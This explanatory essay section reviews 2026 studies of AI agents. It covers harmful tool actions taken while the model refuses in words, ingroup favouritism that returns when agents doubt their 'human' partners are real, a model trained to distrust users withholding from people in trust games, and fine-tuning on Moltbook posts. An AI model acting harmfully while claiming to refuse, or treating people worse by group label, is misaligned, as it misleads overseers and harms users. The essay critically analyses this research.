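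Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice but carry out explicit steps. The rise in upvotes is too small to support this well, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly at the same time. The drop in posting is stronger evidence, but posts had more than doubled the week before, so some of the drop may have been the end of that surge. If the new instruction caused much of the drop, that one sentence from the site affected the agents more than votes have been shown to.

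## Controlled tests of favouritism towards agents and of training on their posts

An agent that calls humans obsolete on Moltbook may still sort its operator's email correctly. Researchers can collect its posts, but they can't see what it does on its operator's computer. To learn whether agents that write hostile posts about humans also treat people with hostility, they would need records of the same agents' posts and behaviour.

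Tests in which models can use software tools show that a model's actions can contradict its words. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. For Llama 4 Scout, the share was about half. Anyone who read only the text could have mistaken these cases for refusals. An AI judge labelled the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

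A model's description of its own behaviour is also a poor guide to what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24). An agent's promise never to harm a human may therefore reflect what AI models generally say more than anything particular to that agent.

### Favouring one's own group because of a label

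People tend to favour their own group even when the group is meaningless. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed this around 1970 by sorting people into arbitrary groups and asking them to divide rewards between other people. Psychologists call a person's own group the ingroup and the other group the outgroup.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave a version of this task to 64 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school. In each trial it chose one of 13 columns, which set the points for two other pupils. Columns on the left favoured the first pupil, columns on the right favoured the second, and column 7 treated them equally. These are five of the columns from one version of the task:

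| Column | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pupil | 19 | 7 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second pupil | −14 | −8 | −2 | 7 | 19 |

An agent called Student 32, in Group A, chose column 7 when both pupils were in Group A and when both were in the other group. It described both choices as fair. When the first pupil was in Group A and the second was not, it chose column 1, which gave the first pupil 21 more points than column 7 and the second 12 fewer. The agent wrote that it wanted "to support my own group member the most".

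Column 1 also has a higher total than column 7 (5 points against −4), but the agent probably wasn't trying to give out as many points as possible, because it didn't choose the same total when it was available for two pupils in the same group.

Wang and colleagues used three versions of the columns, in which favouring one pupil made the other lose roughly twice as much as the first gained, the same amount, or half as much. They ran the task with two groups of agents, and then with one group of agents and another that the prompt described as entirely human, though no people took part. In further runs, they gave the agents reason to doubt that the "humans" were real. The table shows the average column agents chose when deciding between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Lower numbers mean more favouritism.

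| Other group | Double cost | Equal cost | Half cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Humans, mildest doubt | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Humans, strongest doubt | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

When both pupils were in the same group, the averages stayed between 6.47 and 7.41. The agents therefore clearly favoured their own group over another group of agents, but the favouritism disappeared when they were told in the prompt that the others were human. It returned with the strongest doubt, and in two of the three versions it was larger than between agents.

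The average of 2.84 doesn't show how individual agents chose. Most could have chosen column 2 or 3, or about 69% could have chosen column 1 and the rest column 7. The effect of mild doubt is also less certain than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report it as statistically significant, but in the double-cost version the average was only 0.44 columns below the ingroup baseline. That is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two averages are independent, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

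### Why belief in a real person matters

Wang and colleagues think the model picked up group favouritism from human text, and also learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when it believes a human is present. If they are right, a real person could lose this protection if the model mistook them for a bot. Agents often can't check who is writing to them. An agent on Moltbook, for example, would have little reason to suspect that a person had written a message it was reading.

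A more innocent explanation is that an agent may see no harm in giving −14 points to the "humans" in a school exercise if it thinks they are invented. The experiment shows that the agents' fairness depended on what they believed about their partners, but not that they would mistreat someone they knew to be real.

It is also weak evidence that AIs side with other AIs. The role description and task prompt printed in the paper describe the agent as a pupil and never mention that it is an AI, so the model may have written what a loyal schoolchild would do. According to the prompt, the agent's own result also depended on how others allocated points, which gave it a possible reason to favour classmates who might favour it in return.

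Still, the choices are more informative than a post that says "agents first", because the researchers could change one label and measure the effect. The results can show that a label changes how a model divides imaginary points. Finding out whether the same model would give a person worse medical advice, or delete their files, would require testing those actions.

### Later tests with other models

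The closest thing to a replication is *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026), which tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies with labels such as Blue and Gold. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, a label alone led most models to favour their own group. The label led GPT-4.1 mini to give its own side about 6.2 more points than the other. When agents could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to 1.8.

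Part of this fall occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. If an agent keeps four points and divides the other six in the same proportions as before, a gap of 6.2 shrinks to about 3.7. In Chen's test of different wordings, agents kept about four points and the gap was only about 2.6, so having something to lose probably reduced the favouritism. Wang and colleagues' agents had nothing to lose by favouring their classmates, which may have made their bias look stronger than it would be if they had something to lose.

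GPT-4o mini, the model Wang and colleagues used, showed a gap of 2.7 points in Chen's free version and 1.5 in the costly one. Three much newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no gap in either. But when Chen gave them an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than five points, and Opus by only 0.8. When the history showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 18 models favoured the other group too.

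Chen concludes that agents copy how their group behaves and have no fixed loyalty to it. This would matter on a forum where agents read each other's accounts of how they treat people. But Chen's societies contained no humans, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents would copy mistreatment of people.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) did use real labels in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They told 12 open models that they were AI assistants in a study with other AIs and with humans, then showed them seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer to a question. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when all seven were labelled as AIs, and 11.8% when all seven were labelled as human. The 11.8% figure is too close to 13.3% to count as a difference. Models in an arbitrary "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the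 time when it came from "Group Green".

The models thus gave extra weight to AIs but did not discount humans as they discounted other outsiders. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a human label removes the usual penalty. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to defer to people. They also suggest that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case adding a human label would not be expected to change the results. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the preference for AIs. The test measured only whose answers the models followed, not other ways they might treat someone.

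Favouritism can also be hard to see in a log of what agents do. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations of 20 agents from six open model families, with actions such as complimenting, cooperating and criticising. When group labels were visible, agents directed more of their friendly actions at their own group, by 5 to 16 percentage points per turn, but did not choose negative actions more often overall. The bias disappeared when the labels were hidden. A count of hostile messages, like the counts of Moltbook posts, would have missed the bias, because the agents were just as polite overall and only changed whom they were polite to.

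### Whether stated views of humans predict treatment

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' stated trust in humans with their choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half the trials. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time.

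So models that gave humans higher trust ratings often bet against them. The two tasks also differed in that the models saw a track record only before betting. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average trust ratings were close to neutral and the models usually bet on the better predictor. The ratings now showed slightly more preference for algorithms than the bets did, the reverse of the earlier mismatch, so results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

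*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 75% of the models it tested described themselves as more altruistic than their choices showed.

Better evidence of a link comes from changing a model's view of people and then observing how it treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The articles covered the same tasks but gave the users different motives. In one version, a researcher asks for a literature review to share useful findings, and in another, to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users then described users as exploitative and was also more negative about the world in general.

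The researchers had the copies play a trust game. A player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. If the player sends $4, the partner gets $12. If the partner then returns $5, the player ends with $11 and the partner with $7. Sending money is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is likely to return more than the player sent.

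The copy trained on texts about exploitative users sent less to strangers than the copy trained on texts about helpful ones. When shown ten past exchanges in which a person had returned very little, it sent that person an average of $0.08, while the other copy sent about $4.30. It sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was specific to people. Even when the partner had been generous in all ten exchanges, it sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants, the group its training texts had portrayed as exploitative.

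Training texts can therefore move a model's stated view of people and its treatment of them in the same direction, but the two did not always match. The suspicious copy scored low on a trust questionnaire, yet sent strangers more money than the original model did. In a second model, OLMo, the suspicious copy sent strangers less than the original did, but expected slightly more money back than the trusting copy did. A questionnaire would have shown which copy was more suspicious, but not how much money it would risk.

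Training had also made lasting changes to these copies. An agent that calls humans obsolete because its operator asked it to has had no such training, so its post is much weaker evidence of how it would play.

### Training a model on Moltbook posts

Developers train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes Moltbook. In May 2026, Brach and colleagues tested how this might affect a model. They took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and trained it further on the titles and text of about 232,000 Moltbook posts, most of them neutral in tone. They did this with one, two or three passes through the posts.

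As a control, they trained other copies in the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts. They then tested all the copies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. They also asked the copies open-ended questions and had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, score the answers on a scale up to 100 for alignment, which roughly means how well they fit the conduct developers want. The figures after ± are 95% margins of error.

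| Training | Truthfulness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook, light | 0.231 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook, medium | 0.212 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 0.187 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit, light | 0.209 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit, medium | 0.213 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit, heavy | 0.214 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Heavy training on Moltbook cut the truthfulness score from 0.366 to 0.187. The copies trained on Reddit as a control fell to about 0.21 at every training strength, and with light training the Reddit copy did worse than the Moltbook one. It is therefore very unlikely that the large drop depends on anything peculiar to text written by agents, including its talk of awakening or human obsolescence. Training a chat model on forum posts seems to be enough to cause the drop.

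The alignment scores are harder to interpret. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline after training on Moltbook, but the heavily trained copy scored almost the same as the original. The medium copy scored lower, but its margin of error is so wide that the difference could be due to chance. The averages also appear to come from very few scores. The judge rated coherence at the same time, and the original model's coherence score was 99.38 ± 1.23, exactly what seven scores of 100 and one of 95 would produce. If each alignment average also comes from eight scores, only the heavily trained Reddit copy clearly did worse than the original.

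Brach and colleagues' control matched the number of posts but not their length or subject, and they tested only one base model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that superficial features such as the length of the training answers can affect whether a model seems to become misaligned or to recover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a closer control, pairing nearly every harmful training set with one that had the same prompts, subject and format but harmless answers. Across 104 models trained on the harmless versions, the average change in misalignment was close to zero.

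A similar control for Moltbook would rewrite the hostile posts and leave the rest unchanged. If the 0.47% share from the keyword count holds for this collection, about 1,100 posts would need rewriting. Even so few might matter, since Kumar and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about users shifted when texts about exploitative users made up 1% of its training text. But those texts all made the same claim, while friendly posts about humans far outnumbered hostile ones on Moltbook.

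Neither of Brach and colleagues' tests measured the model's attitude towards humans. A model can repeat a myth about nutrition without being hostile to people, and a single alignment score doesn't distinguish contempt for people from reckless financial advice. The team has published the trained models, so other researchers could test them with the trust game and compare those trained on Moltbook posts with those trained on Reddit posts.
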